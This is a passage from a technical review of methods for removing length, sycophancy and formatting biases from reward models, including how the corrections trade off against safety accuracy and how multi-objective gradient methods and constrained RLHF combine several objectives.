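Wang and colleagues provide the best test of the prediction about refusals because they report the two kinds of safety prompt separately. They first trained an ordinary reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 preference pairs. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of its weights and recorded how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of benchmark loss $\phi_i$ to training pair $j$ is

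$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that pair and $L$ is the average training loss. If $\ell_j - L$ and the Hard loss tend to fall together, $\chi_{ij}$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

The researchers aimed to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones. They solved for the pair weights that should produce those changes, then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five seeds. The last column is the mean of the other three.

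| Category | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 | +4.0 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | −2.2 | +13.7 | 0.0 |
| Safety, should refuse | −6.3 | +0.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 |
| Safety, should answer | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 | −15.6 |
| Overall | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |

The overall change was only −0.4 points, but accuracy on harmless prompts fell by 15.6 points. On Normal comparisons, it fell from 92.2% to 75.4%, as expected from the argument about length. Accuracy on harmful prompts rose there, also as expected, but only from 98.6% to 99.4%, because the original model made almost no mistakes on them. It fell only on Easy comparisons, where the correct refusal has the richer style and the correction works against it.

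On Chat, the corrected model seems to have lost a shortcut rather than skill. It scored 65.5% on Easy comparisons and 65.9% on Hard ones, so it no longer favored style, and its Normal accuracy did not fall. On Mathematics, Easy accuracy also fell while Hard accuracy rose, but there was a small drop of 2.2 points on Normal comparisons (standard error 0.7) that may be a real loss of skill.

On code, the model got about 73% of Easy comparisons and 29% of Hard ones right both before and after the correction, so a large style bias remained. Its Normal accuracy was 52%, close to guessing, so it had almost no code-judging skill to lose.

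### Tracing the loss to training pairs

Wang and colleagues then looked for the training pairs behind the drop in accuracy on harmless prompts. They found 2,112 pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Nearly all came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and involved harmless prompts with alarming wording. The average weight was 0.97 across all pairs but only 0.27 for these, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. The retrained model was therefore trained on several hundred examples that ranked a refusal above a helpful answer to a harmless question.

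The researchers then reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained. On harmless prompts, the drop in Easy accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the drop in Normal accuracy shrank from 16.8 to 4.5. Average accuracy on these prompts across the three difficulty levels returned to its original 87.8%. The overall gain in Hard accuracy was 14.6 points, compared with 14.2 before the reset, so most of the damage to safety was not needed to achieve that gain.

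Length explains about 60% of the reduction in weight, and the rest is specific to refusals. This estimate is based on a comparison with other pairs that had no refusal but a chosen answer more than twice as long as the rejected one. Their average weight was 0.56.

A cruder correction, which set the weights from the difference in length alone, did more damage. The researchers matched its strength to that of their own method. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0% and Easy accuracy fell by 41 points to 46.3%, reversing the original bias. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points. They did not tune this baseline, and a weaker correction might have done better.

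### When the target names every category

Someone had to find the harmful pairs in order to reset the weights. Wang and colleagues also tried a finer target, which was to raise Easy loss, lower Hard loss and keep Normal loss unchanged separately in each of the five categories. The table compares the two targets, with each RM-Bench category averaged over the three difficulty levels.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Coarse target | Finer target |
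|---|---|---|
| Chat | +4.0 | +4.9 |
| Code | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Mathematics | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Safety, should answer | −15.6 | +3.0 |
| RM-Bench overall | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −4.3 |

With the finer target, no RM-Bench category lost more than a fraction of a point, and Hard accuracy still rose by 10.2 points. On this benchmark, much of the style bias could be removed with little or no loss of safety or reasoning accuracy.

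On RewardBench 2, the loss tripled to 4.3 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The method used RM-Bench losses to set the weights, so it directly protected only the categories that RM-Bench measures. The paper doesn't break the RewardBench 2 loss down by domain, so it could be a small decline across all six domains or a large drop in one.

The label swaps are a plausible cause of the drop in accuracy. The finer target swapped 18% of the pairs, compared with 5% for the coarse one, and many of the swapped labels were presumably correct. A transfer experiment supports this explanation. Training a Llama 3.1 8B model with the same weights lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.8 points but raised Hard accuracy by only 1.9 points. If the drop came only from giving up a style cue, it should have been smaller, because the model gave up so little of the cue.

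### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

A correction can reduce safety even if it does not explicitly target length. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, propose CARP, which rewards answers for reflecting the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. This should be easy if the answer addresses the question. Padding and flattery should not help, because they could accompany any question.

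The decoder's reconstruction error $s$ then enters the preference loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r + k\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

As before, $\Delta r$ is the chosen answer's lead, and $k$ sets the strength. The best-fitting score is the ordinary score minus $k s$, which favors answers with low error.

On a harmful prompt, the extra term works against the right answer, because a dangerous answer reveals far more about the question than "I can't help with that" does. Lu and colleagues anticipated this problem and switched the term off whenever the chosen answer's error exceeded the rejected answer's by more than a threshold, which affected about 7% of the training pairs.

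The table compares CARP with RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial training pairs so that features unrelated to the prompt stop predicting the label. It shows how much each method changed RewardBench scores from those of an uncorrected reward model, in percentage points, for two sizes of Gemma 2.

| Category | RRM, 2B | CARP, 2B | RRM, 9B | CARP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
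| Chat Hard | +2.4 | +4.2 | +4.6 | +5.5 |
| Safety | −14.3 | −4.2 | −8.8 | −1.5 |
| Reasoning | +13.3 | +5.4 | +8.5 | +7.0 |
| Average of the four categories | 0.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| Average over all prompts | +3.1 | +2.1 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

Reasoning improved and safety declined in all four cases. For the smaller model with RRM, safety fell 14 points and reasoning rose 13, so the two changes almost cancel in the average across categories. The same model's average over all prompts rose 3 points, because RewardBench has about twice as many reasoning prompts as safety prompts.

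RRM's safety losses are too large and too consistent to be noise, but they may not be typical of the method, because Lu and colleagues had to modify it. RRM's artificial pairs include ties, which the Bradley-Terry model does not allow for. The losses may occur because a stock refusal looks much the same whatever the prompt, so a model that learns to give less weight to prompt-independent features may also give less weight to refusals.

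Accuracy falls less with CARP. The 9B model got 11 more of the 740 safety prompts wrong, a difference that could easily be chance when comparing single training runs. The 2B model got 31 more wrong. Lu and colleagues accept that CARP may do worse than an ordinary reward model on safety, and attribute this to the conflict between following a harmful prompt's intent and refusing it.

If that explanation is right, CARP's errors should occur mainly on prompts that call for a refusal, whereas a length correction's errors occur on prompts that call for an answer. The two corrections might then partly offset each other. The results do not separate the two kinds of safety prompt, so this remains unconfirmed.

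### Corrections without a regression

Other corrections improved every category. One is DIR (debiasing via information optimization), the classifier-based penalty by Li and colleagues described earlier. In one experiment, the researchers planted a sycophancy bias by inserting "Yes, you are right." into 40% or 80% of their training examples, with the phrase in the chosen answer in 70% of those. They trained one model with a length penalty and another with penalties for both length and sycophancy. The table gives each model's change on RM-Bench relative to an uncorrected model, in percentage points.

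| Category | Length only, 40% | Both, 40% | Length only, 80% | Both, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +0.4 | +4.2 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Mathematics | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Code | −0.6 | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Safety | +4.6 | +4.2 | +6.4 | +7.2 |
| Normal comparisons | −0.4 | +2.3 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| Overall | +1.2 | +2.7 | +2.8 | +3.1 |

The models with both penalties gained in every category at both levels of contamination. They also gained about 2 points on Normal comparisons, so they did not just trade Easy accuracy for Hard accuracy. The largest gains were on safety, where the other corrections did worst. Part of the safety gain may come from length correction, which helps on harmful prompts. RM-Bench has almost twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, and separate results for the two would show whether accuracy fell on harmless prompts despite the overall gain.

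The two penalties did weaken each other's effect on the biases. To test sycophancy, the researchers added the planted phrase to the rejected answers. At 40% contamination, the uncorrected model ranked 82.6% of these pairs correctly, compared with 88.6% for the model with only the sycophancy penalty and 84.4% for the model with both. Adding the length penalty therefore cut the gain from 6.0 percentage points to 1.8. The sycophancy penalty also weakened the length correction. The correlation between score and length was 0.481 with no correction, 0.424 with only the length penalty and 0.445 with both. At 80% contamination, the penalties again weakened each other, but the loss of sycophancy resistance was much smaller.

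Li and colleagues describe this as a controlled trade-off without conflicting gradients, but they do not report measuring the gradients. They also give no sycophancy results for the length-only model, so readers cannot tell whether the length penalty itself encouraged sycophancy or the two penalties interacted.

A stronger penalty has the familiar drawbacks. A separate experiment corrected only length and raised the penalty's weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 10.

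| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.9 | 71.2 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Code | 51.6 | 52.7 |
| Safety | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Easy | 88.9 | 74.9 |
| Normal | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| Hard | 47.9 | 64.4 |
| Overall | 69.4 | 70.2 |

The stronger penalty lowers accuracy by 14 points on Easy comparisons and raises it by more than that on Hard ones, although the scores by category show no apparent harm. (The three difficulty scores at $\lambda = 1$ average slightly more than the overall score; a Hard score nearer 45.5% would make them agree.) Most of the Easy drop probably comes from losing a shortcut, but the 2.3-point drop on Normal comparisons may reflect a loss of skill. RewardBench accuracy also fell sharply at $\lambda = 10$, and Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments.

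DIR also corrected a preference for formatting that had been planted with a small number of false labels. The uncorrected model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, and DIR brought both figures close to 50%. On RewardBench, DIR lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 93.0% in the category where the uncorrected model had done best, and raised it by 6.5 to 8.7 points in the other three.

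For comparison, the researchers deleted the planted pairs and trained an ordinary model. This removed the formatting preference as well as DIR did, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points in all four categories. Deleting about 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled, should not make a model less accurate. The loss of the formatting cue can't easily explain the drop either, because DIR removed the same preference and accuracy mostly rose. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, and if it is large enough to cause these drops, some of DIR's gains could also be due to chance.

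Formatting corrections can also preserve an existing reward model's skill. SteerRM, a method by Sun and colleagues (2026), suppresses internal features associated with Markdown formatting without retraining the model. In the results Wang and colleagues quote for three reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 5.7 to 10.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by 4.3 to 5.5, while Normal accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.8.

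The broadest evidence comes from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it from each answer's score. Across 33 reward models, this correction raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. Length correction therefore doesn't have to lower average accuracy. But this average is taken over both models and categories, so it could still include large losses in some of them, as FsfairX's RM-Bench average did when its scores were corrected with a fitted length curve.

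### Letting the prompt decide how much length matters

All the length corrections so far apply the same rule to every prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this lowered reward models' accuracy because it neglected the legitimate influence of length. Their argument fits the earlier failures, in which length balancing made a reward model worse on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

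Their remedy, ALBM, adds a component that reads the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. In simplified form, the score becomes

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,l(y),$$

where $q$ is the quality part, $l$ is the length part and $w(x)$ depends on the prompt. A request for the capital of France should get a $w$ near zero, and a request for a detailed tutorial should get a larger one. Bu and colleagues report less unnecessary verbosity and better overall quality.

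An adaptive rule could also protect harmless safety prompts, but only if it can distinguish them from harmful ones. It would have to keep giving credit for a long answer about killing a video-game enemy, but not for one about killing a real person. That requires much the same judgement that the safety category tests.

Li and colleagues compared three length corrections in policy training: ALBM, DIR and the fixed length deduction from the first section. They used PPO to train two Llama models, one that its developers had already tuned with human feedback and one that had been trained only to follow instructions. The table gives percentage-point changes on four reasoning tests relative to training with Skywork's ordinary reward model. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and ProcessBench tests whether a model can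 find the errors in worked solutions.

| Starting model and correction | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | ProcessBench | Average of all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, fixed deduction | −8.6 | −7.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −2.0 |
| Tuned, ALBM | −0.5 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −3.4 | +0.6 |
| Tuned, DIR | +0.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 | −1.8 | +2.9 |
| Instruction-only, fixed deduction | −1.0 | +2.4 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
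| Instruction-only, ALBM | +0.7 | +3.1 | −1.6 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Instruction-only, DIR | +0.9 | +6.1 | +0.3 | +3.5 | +2.3 |

With the tuned model, the fixed deduction lowered all four reasoning scores. Average accuracy across the nine tests fell by only 2 points because accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension exam, rose by 25 points; on the other eight, it fell by an average of 5.3. The drop is consistent with the policy cutting useful steps to save tokens, but the instruction-only model lost much less on mathematics and improved at programming.

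ALBM and DIR largely avoided these losses. Their scores on individual tests mostly changed little. ALBM's 2.4-point fall on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, amounts to four problems. Each result also appears to come from a single training run.

The RACE scores are a reason for caution about the whole comparison. The tuned model scored 66.5% before training, 53.9% after training with the ordinary reward model and 78.9% with the fixed deduction. PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to change reading ability that much. Training may instead have changed how the policies present their answers, which can affect automatic grading. This could also explain some of the apparent losses in mathematics and programming.

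## Can multi-objective training remove the conflict?

Most of the joint corrections described so far add several penalties to the preference loss, with weights fixed in advance. If one penalty then undoes the effect of another, the cause may be the choice of weights or the way training combines the objectives. Multi-objective optimisation offers other ways to combine them. Some of these methods prevent a training step from improving one objective while worsening another, but none can remove a conflict that comes from the data.

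### Pareto optimality and weighted sums

One model dominates another if it is no worse on any loss and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no achievable model dominates it, and all such models together form the Pareto front. On the front, a developer can improve one objective only by giving up some of another. Suppose a developer can train four reward models and wants both of these numbers to be low:

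| Model | Dependence on length | Dependence on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.42 |

A and B both dominate C. The other three are Pareto optimal, and choosing among them means deciding how much each bias matters.

The usual way to choose a model is scalarisation, which minimises a weighted sum of the losses. With positive weights, the minimum is always Pareto optimal, but there may be Pareto-optimal models that no weights select. If length gets weight $w$ and flattery gets $1-w$, D has a lower weighted sum than A only when $w$ is below 0.4, and a lower one than B only when $w$ is above 0.6, so no weighting selects D. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) note in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that when every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some choice of weights reaches each point on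 the Pareto front. Neural networks' losses are not convex, which is one argument for more elaborate methods.

Pareto optimality covers only the losses included in training. A reward model can be Pareto optimal for length and flattery while its preference for confident answers grows, because no loss penalizes that preference.

### A step that lowers one penalty and raises another

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each taken in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. In that case, a small enough step against only one of the gradients raises the other loss.

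For a two-dimensional example, take a reward model whose score is $a$ times length plus $b$ times confidence, and suppose the two features have a correlation of −0.5 because hedging adds words. Each penalty is half the squared covariance between the score and one feature:

$$P_1 = \tfrac12 (a - 0.5b)^2, \qquad P_2 = \tfrac12 (b - 0.5a)^2.$$

At $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$, the gradients are $g_1 = (1, -0.5)$ for the length penalty and $g_2 = (-0.125, 0.25)$ for the confidence penalty. Their cosine similarity is −0.8. The length gradient is four times as long, so it dominates the sum, $(0.875, -0.25)$. A gradient descent step along this sum with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the length penalty from 0.500 to 0.320 but raises the confidence penalty from 0.031 to 0.075.

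Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1.$$

PCGrad changes the gradients only if they conflict. Here it gives $g_1' = (0.6, 0.3)$ and $g_2' = (0.075, 0.15)$, which add up to $(0.675, 0.45)$. A step against this sum lowers both penalties.

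An older method, MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm), takes a weighted average of the gradients and chooses the weights that make the average as short as possible. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to deep networks. In the example, MGDA gives weight 0.18 to the length gradient and 0.82 to the confidence gradient. The resulting direction, $(0.077, 0.115)$, lowers both penalties at the same slow rate.

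| After one step of size 0.2 | $a$ | $b$ | Length penalty | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.031 |
| Plain sum | 1.325 | 1.050 | 0.320 | 0.075 |
| PCGrad | 1.365 | 0.910 | 0.414 | 0.026 |
| MGDA | 1.485 | 0.977 | 0.496 | 0.028 |

The plain sum lowers the total most, and it raises the confidence penalty only temporarily. After 18 such steps that penalty is below its starting value, and with enough steps both penalties approach zero, because $a = b = 0$ satisfies both. A conflict between gradients therefore doesn't show that two corrections are incompatible. Yu and colleagues write that conflict is not harmful on its own. They expect damage when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, which causes a step's benefit to the dominant objective to be overestimated and its harm to the other to be underestimated.

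PCGrad's guarantee is also local. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies the projection to two rewards for language-model agents, cautions that the projection does not ensure steady improvement at realistic step sizes or agreement between later gradients. With more than two objectives, the result can depend on the order of the projections, so PCGrad randomizes it. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to prove where it converges.

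### When the labels are the other objective

The two penalties in the example share a minimum, but a debiasing penalty and the preference loss often don't, because the labels may favor responses with the bias.

Suppose the labels pull the length coefficient $a$ towards 1, with a loss of $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, while the length penalty, $\tfrac12 a^2$, pulls it towards 0. Every value between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal, since lowering one loss raises the other. Minimizing an equally weighted sum gives $a = 0.5$. At $a = 0.9$, the gradients are −0.1 and 0.9. Because they have opposite signs, each projection in PCGrad removes the whole gradient, and training stops at 0.9. It would also stop at 0.2 if it started there. MGDA stops too, because some weighted average of the two gradients is zero.

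Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect the second outcome to be rare in practice because gradients estimated from small batches are noisy.

Noise may keep training moving, but it doesn't reveal the right value of $a$, which depends on why the labels favour length. If the annotators were hasty, $a$ should be 0 and the preference loss should rise. If they were rewarding thoroughness that the reward model can't detect any other way, $a$ should not be reduced all the way to 0. An optimiser that never lets any loss rise would preserve the bias in the first case, because its objectives include fitting the annotators' mistakes.

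### Do the special methods beat a weighted sum?

In 2022 two groups tested whether methods such as PCGrad and MGDA improve on ordinary training, which minimizes a weighted sum of the losses. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into two languages at once. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying the weights, and the results traced a trade-off curve between the two languages. With French and Chinese, the multi-objective methods all produced models on that curve, so a weighted sum with the right weights did just as well. These methods adjust their weights during training, but in most runs the weights hardly moved.

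The special methods did worse on French and Romanian. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. Weights near 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French gave the best test results for both languages, so the test data showed no trade-off between them. The special methods gave the two languages nearly equal weights and did much worse than this, probably because the model overfitted the small Romanian dataset.

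*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion. Kurin and colleagues added the losses without tuning their weights and applied standard safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping and penalties on large network weights. No specialized multi-task method consistently did better in image recognition or reinforcement learning. They suggest that these methods help mainly by limiting overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do.

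Both groups think earlier papers compared their methods with poorly tuned baselines. Xin and colleagues found that testing only three widely spaced learning rates made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. An apparent gain from PCGrad could therefore come from a lucky learning rate, even if the researchers repeated each run with several seeds.

The special methods also take more computation because they need a separate gradient for each objective. In the translation experiments, MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A model four times as deep, trained with a plain weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second. Deeper models did better on both languages at once, so part of the conflict there came from limited capacity. A larger reward model might likewise be better able to represent length and thoroughness separately, but it would not change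 what the annotators preferred.

### What newer work adds

Later studies have applied these methods to preference training for language models. These studies train policies, mostly with several preference datasets or reward models, so they provide only indirect evidence about debiasing penalties inside one reward model.

MGDA is known to favour objectives with small gradients. An objective that is almost solved has a small gradient, so MGDA can give it nearly all the weight and stall. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) addresses this by dividing each objective's gradient by its loss before choosing the weights, so that objectives with more room to improve get more weight. On an artificial problem in which two losses share a minimum, this method came close to the minimum in 265 steps. Equal weights took 1,201 steps, and standard MGDA never reached it.

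The advantage was much smaller on language models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b-it with DPO on four separately rated qualities, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Quality | Before training | Equal weights | MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
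| Honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.2 |

MGDA-Decoupled was the only method that significantly improved overall quality over the starting model, by 2.3 points. But it led equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the separate qualities, and the significance tests compared each method with the starting model, not with equal weights. On a smaller Qwen model, an older variant of MGDA did slightly better than MGDA-Decoupled on three of the four qualities.

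Other comparisons are mixed. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) reports that an efficient approximation of MGDA was sometimes unstable and sometimes did worse than a weighted sum. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which adapts MGDA to RLHF, points out that the original algorithm finds a single Pareto-optimal solution regardless of which objectives the user cares about most.

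Chen, Li and colleagues address that problem in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) by modifying CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent). CAGrad starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adjusts it to help the objective that would otherwise do worst. When a user cares much more about one objective, this adjustment can shift training too far towards the other. They therefore cap each objective's share of the adjustment at its user-chosen weight. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad assigns shares of 0.1 and 0.9, the cap reduces the second share to 0.2. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks with three model families.

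Chen and colleagues also prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, their method can converge only to stationary points of the original weighted sum, where its gradient is zero. The adjustment can therefore speed up training or steer it to a better stationary point, but the weights still determine which compromises are available.

Gradients conflict in some cases but not in others. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) studied models that both interpret and create images, and found that the gradients for the two tasks were almost perpendicular. PCGrad had nothing to remove, so it gave nearly the same update as adding the gradients. The main problem was a large difference in the gradients' sizes, which PCGrad does not correct. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), by contrast, one network learns both to select database columns and to write queries, and the two gradients conflicted often throughout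 training. Adding them could make the network worse at both tasks, and the paper reports that PCGrad was needed to stabilise training.

A developer who suspects that two debiasing penalties interfere should therefore measure the sizes of their gradients and the angle between them before choosing a remedy. If the angle is close to 90 degrees and one gradient is ten times as large as the other, changing the weight on one penalty is enough.

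### Separate heads for length and quality

Some reward models separate the objectives in their architecture. *ODIN* (2024) gives a reward model two outputs, or heads, which read the same internal representation. One head produces a quality score $q$ and the other a length score $l$. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the labels. In simplified form, with $n$ for the number of tokens in the answer, the loss is

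$$-\log \sigma(\Delta q + \Delta l) + |\mathrm{corr}(q, n)| - \mathrm{corr}(l, n) + |W_q \cdot W_l|.$$

$\Delta q$ and $\Delta l$ are the margins by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one on quality and length. The two correlation terms push the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to be strongly correlated with length. The last term keeps the heads' weights, $W_q$ and $W_l$, perpendicular. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $q$.

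Preventing a reward model from using length can make it rely more on confidence, as the three-feature model in the second section showed. With separate heads for length and quality, the length head can account for the labels' bias toward long answers, so the quality head is less likely to use confidence as a proxy for length.

However, requiring the quality score to be uncorrelated with length can overcorrect. In that model's worked case, confidence and quality are both correlated with length. Ignoring the perpendicularity term and any rescaling, the quality head can reach zero correlation only by subtracting 0.8 points per unit of length, while the length head adds 1.8 so that the sum still fits the labels. A policy trained on the quality head then has an average quality of 0.19, compared with 0.25 when only the original length term is removed. Bu and colleagues' objection to fixed rules,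 that some prompts call for long answers, also applies here.

In tests on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-rated conversations, the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.422 to 0.008. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But results for the two kinds of pair show that much of the bias remained.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when the better answer is shorter |
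|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When the shorter answer was better, ODIN still chose the longer one more than half the time. The better answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the standard model chose the longer answer in about 78% of all pairs and ODIN in about 73%. As with PRISM, a pooled correlation near zero can hide a preference for longer answers.

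Policies trained with ODIN nevertheless did better than policies trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty. GPT-4 and eight student raters both preferred the ODIN policies' answers when average answer lengths were similar. Scores on four benchmarks, including difficult reasoning tasks and a multiple-choice exam, mostly changed by less than a point. The researchers did not measure whether the policies became more confident or more flattering.

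The two-head design could extend to more biases, with a head for each, but ODIN's training needs a measurement of each bias. Length is easy to measure by counting tokens, whereas a flattery head would need flattery ratings. If the ratings missed some kinds of flattery, the quality head could still reward those kinds.

### Nineteen attributes and a gate

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. ArmoRM's developers froze an existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B and fitted a linear layer to predict ratings from eight datasets. A small network called the gate then weights each attribute according to the prompt. Safety, for example, should count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics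 problem.

Most of the attribute scores turned out to rise with verbosity. The gate can't correct for this because its weights are never negative, so the developers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score $v$ from each attribute score $r_i$ first:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i v.$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that $r_i'$ has no rank correlation with $v$ on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers.

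The gate can restore some of the correlation. Suppose that after the subtraction, an attribute has a covariance with verbosity of +0.2 on coding prompts and −0.2 on equally common chat prompts, so the average is zero. If the gate gives the attribute a weight of 0.8 on coding prompts and 0.2 on chat prompts, its contribution to the final score has a covariance with verbosity of +0.16 on coding prompts and +0.06 on average. A developer therefore needs to test the final score as well as the separate attributes.

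The table compares ArmoRM's accuracy on RewardBench with that of the ordinary reward model from which it was built.

| Category | Ordinary reward model (%) | ArmoRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall score | 83.6 | 89.0 |

The large gains on Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning show that a reward model can improve in several categories at once, with only a small drop on Chat. But ArmoRM differs from the ordinary model in its attribute ratings, its verbosity correction, its gate and the preference data that trained the gate. Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report a version without the verbosity correction, so its contribution is unknown.

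The heads may overlap too much for a developer to tell from their labels why an answer scored well, or to adjust one attribute without affecting the others. The correlation with verbosity is one reason to doubt that they are separate. In informal tests of the individual heads, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, and the safety and honesty scores 0.86. Giving more weight to safety therefore also rewards most of what the honesty head detects.

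The heads do partly measure the attributes they are named for. On pairs of answers that human raters had scored as differing mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head identified the wordier answer 95% of the time. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head identified the more helpful answer 67% of the time and the safety head 71%. The difference is 8 of 200 pairs and could be chance, but these pairs should have given a safety head little basis for choosing the more helpful answer.

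On pairs that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the helpfulness head agreed with annotators only 43% of the time. When annotators choose the less harmful answer, they often reject the more helpful one, so an accurate helpfulness head should disagree with them on many of those pairs. This makes the low agreement weaker evidence that the head is mislabelled.

Lamparth and colleagues treat ODIN and ArmoRM as corrections of a single bias, since each removes only length or verbosity bias. They also argue that correcting several biases at once doesn't help if developers still test the result only on a fixed audit set.

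### Constraints instead of weights

A weight sets how strongly training penalizes each bias, but developers often have a specific target, such as safety accuracy of at least 90%. Constrained training lets them state the target and adjusts the weights to meet it.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use this idea to stop a policy from exploiting its rewards. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two component rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other measures of text quality and diversity as a proxy for human judgement.

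When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose at first and then fell. They call the value of a reward at which the evaluation score peaks its proxy point, because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful stand-in for quality. The aim of constrained training is to bring each component to its proxy point, $\theta_i$, and hold it there:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i (v_i - \theta_i).$$

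Here $v_i$ is the policy's average on component $i$, and $v_0$ is a reward for staying close to the original model. The multipliers $\mu_i$ replace fixed weights. Each multiplier grows when its component is below its threshold and shrinks when it is above. For example, with a threshold of 0.48, a current average of 0.44 and an update rate of 5, the multiplier rises by 0.2. In a second version, multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a component back down if it overshoots.

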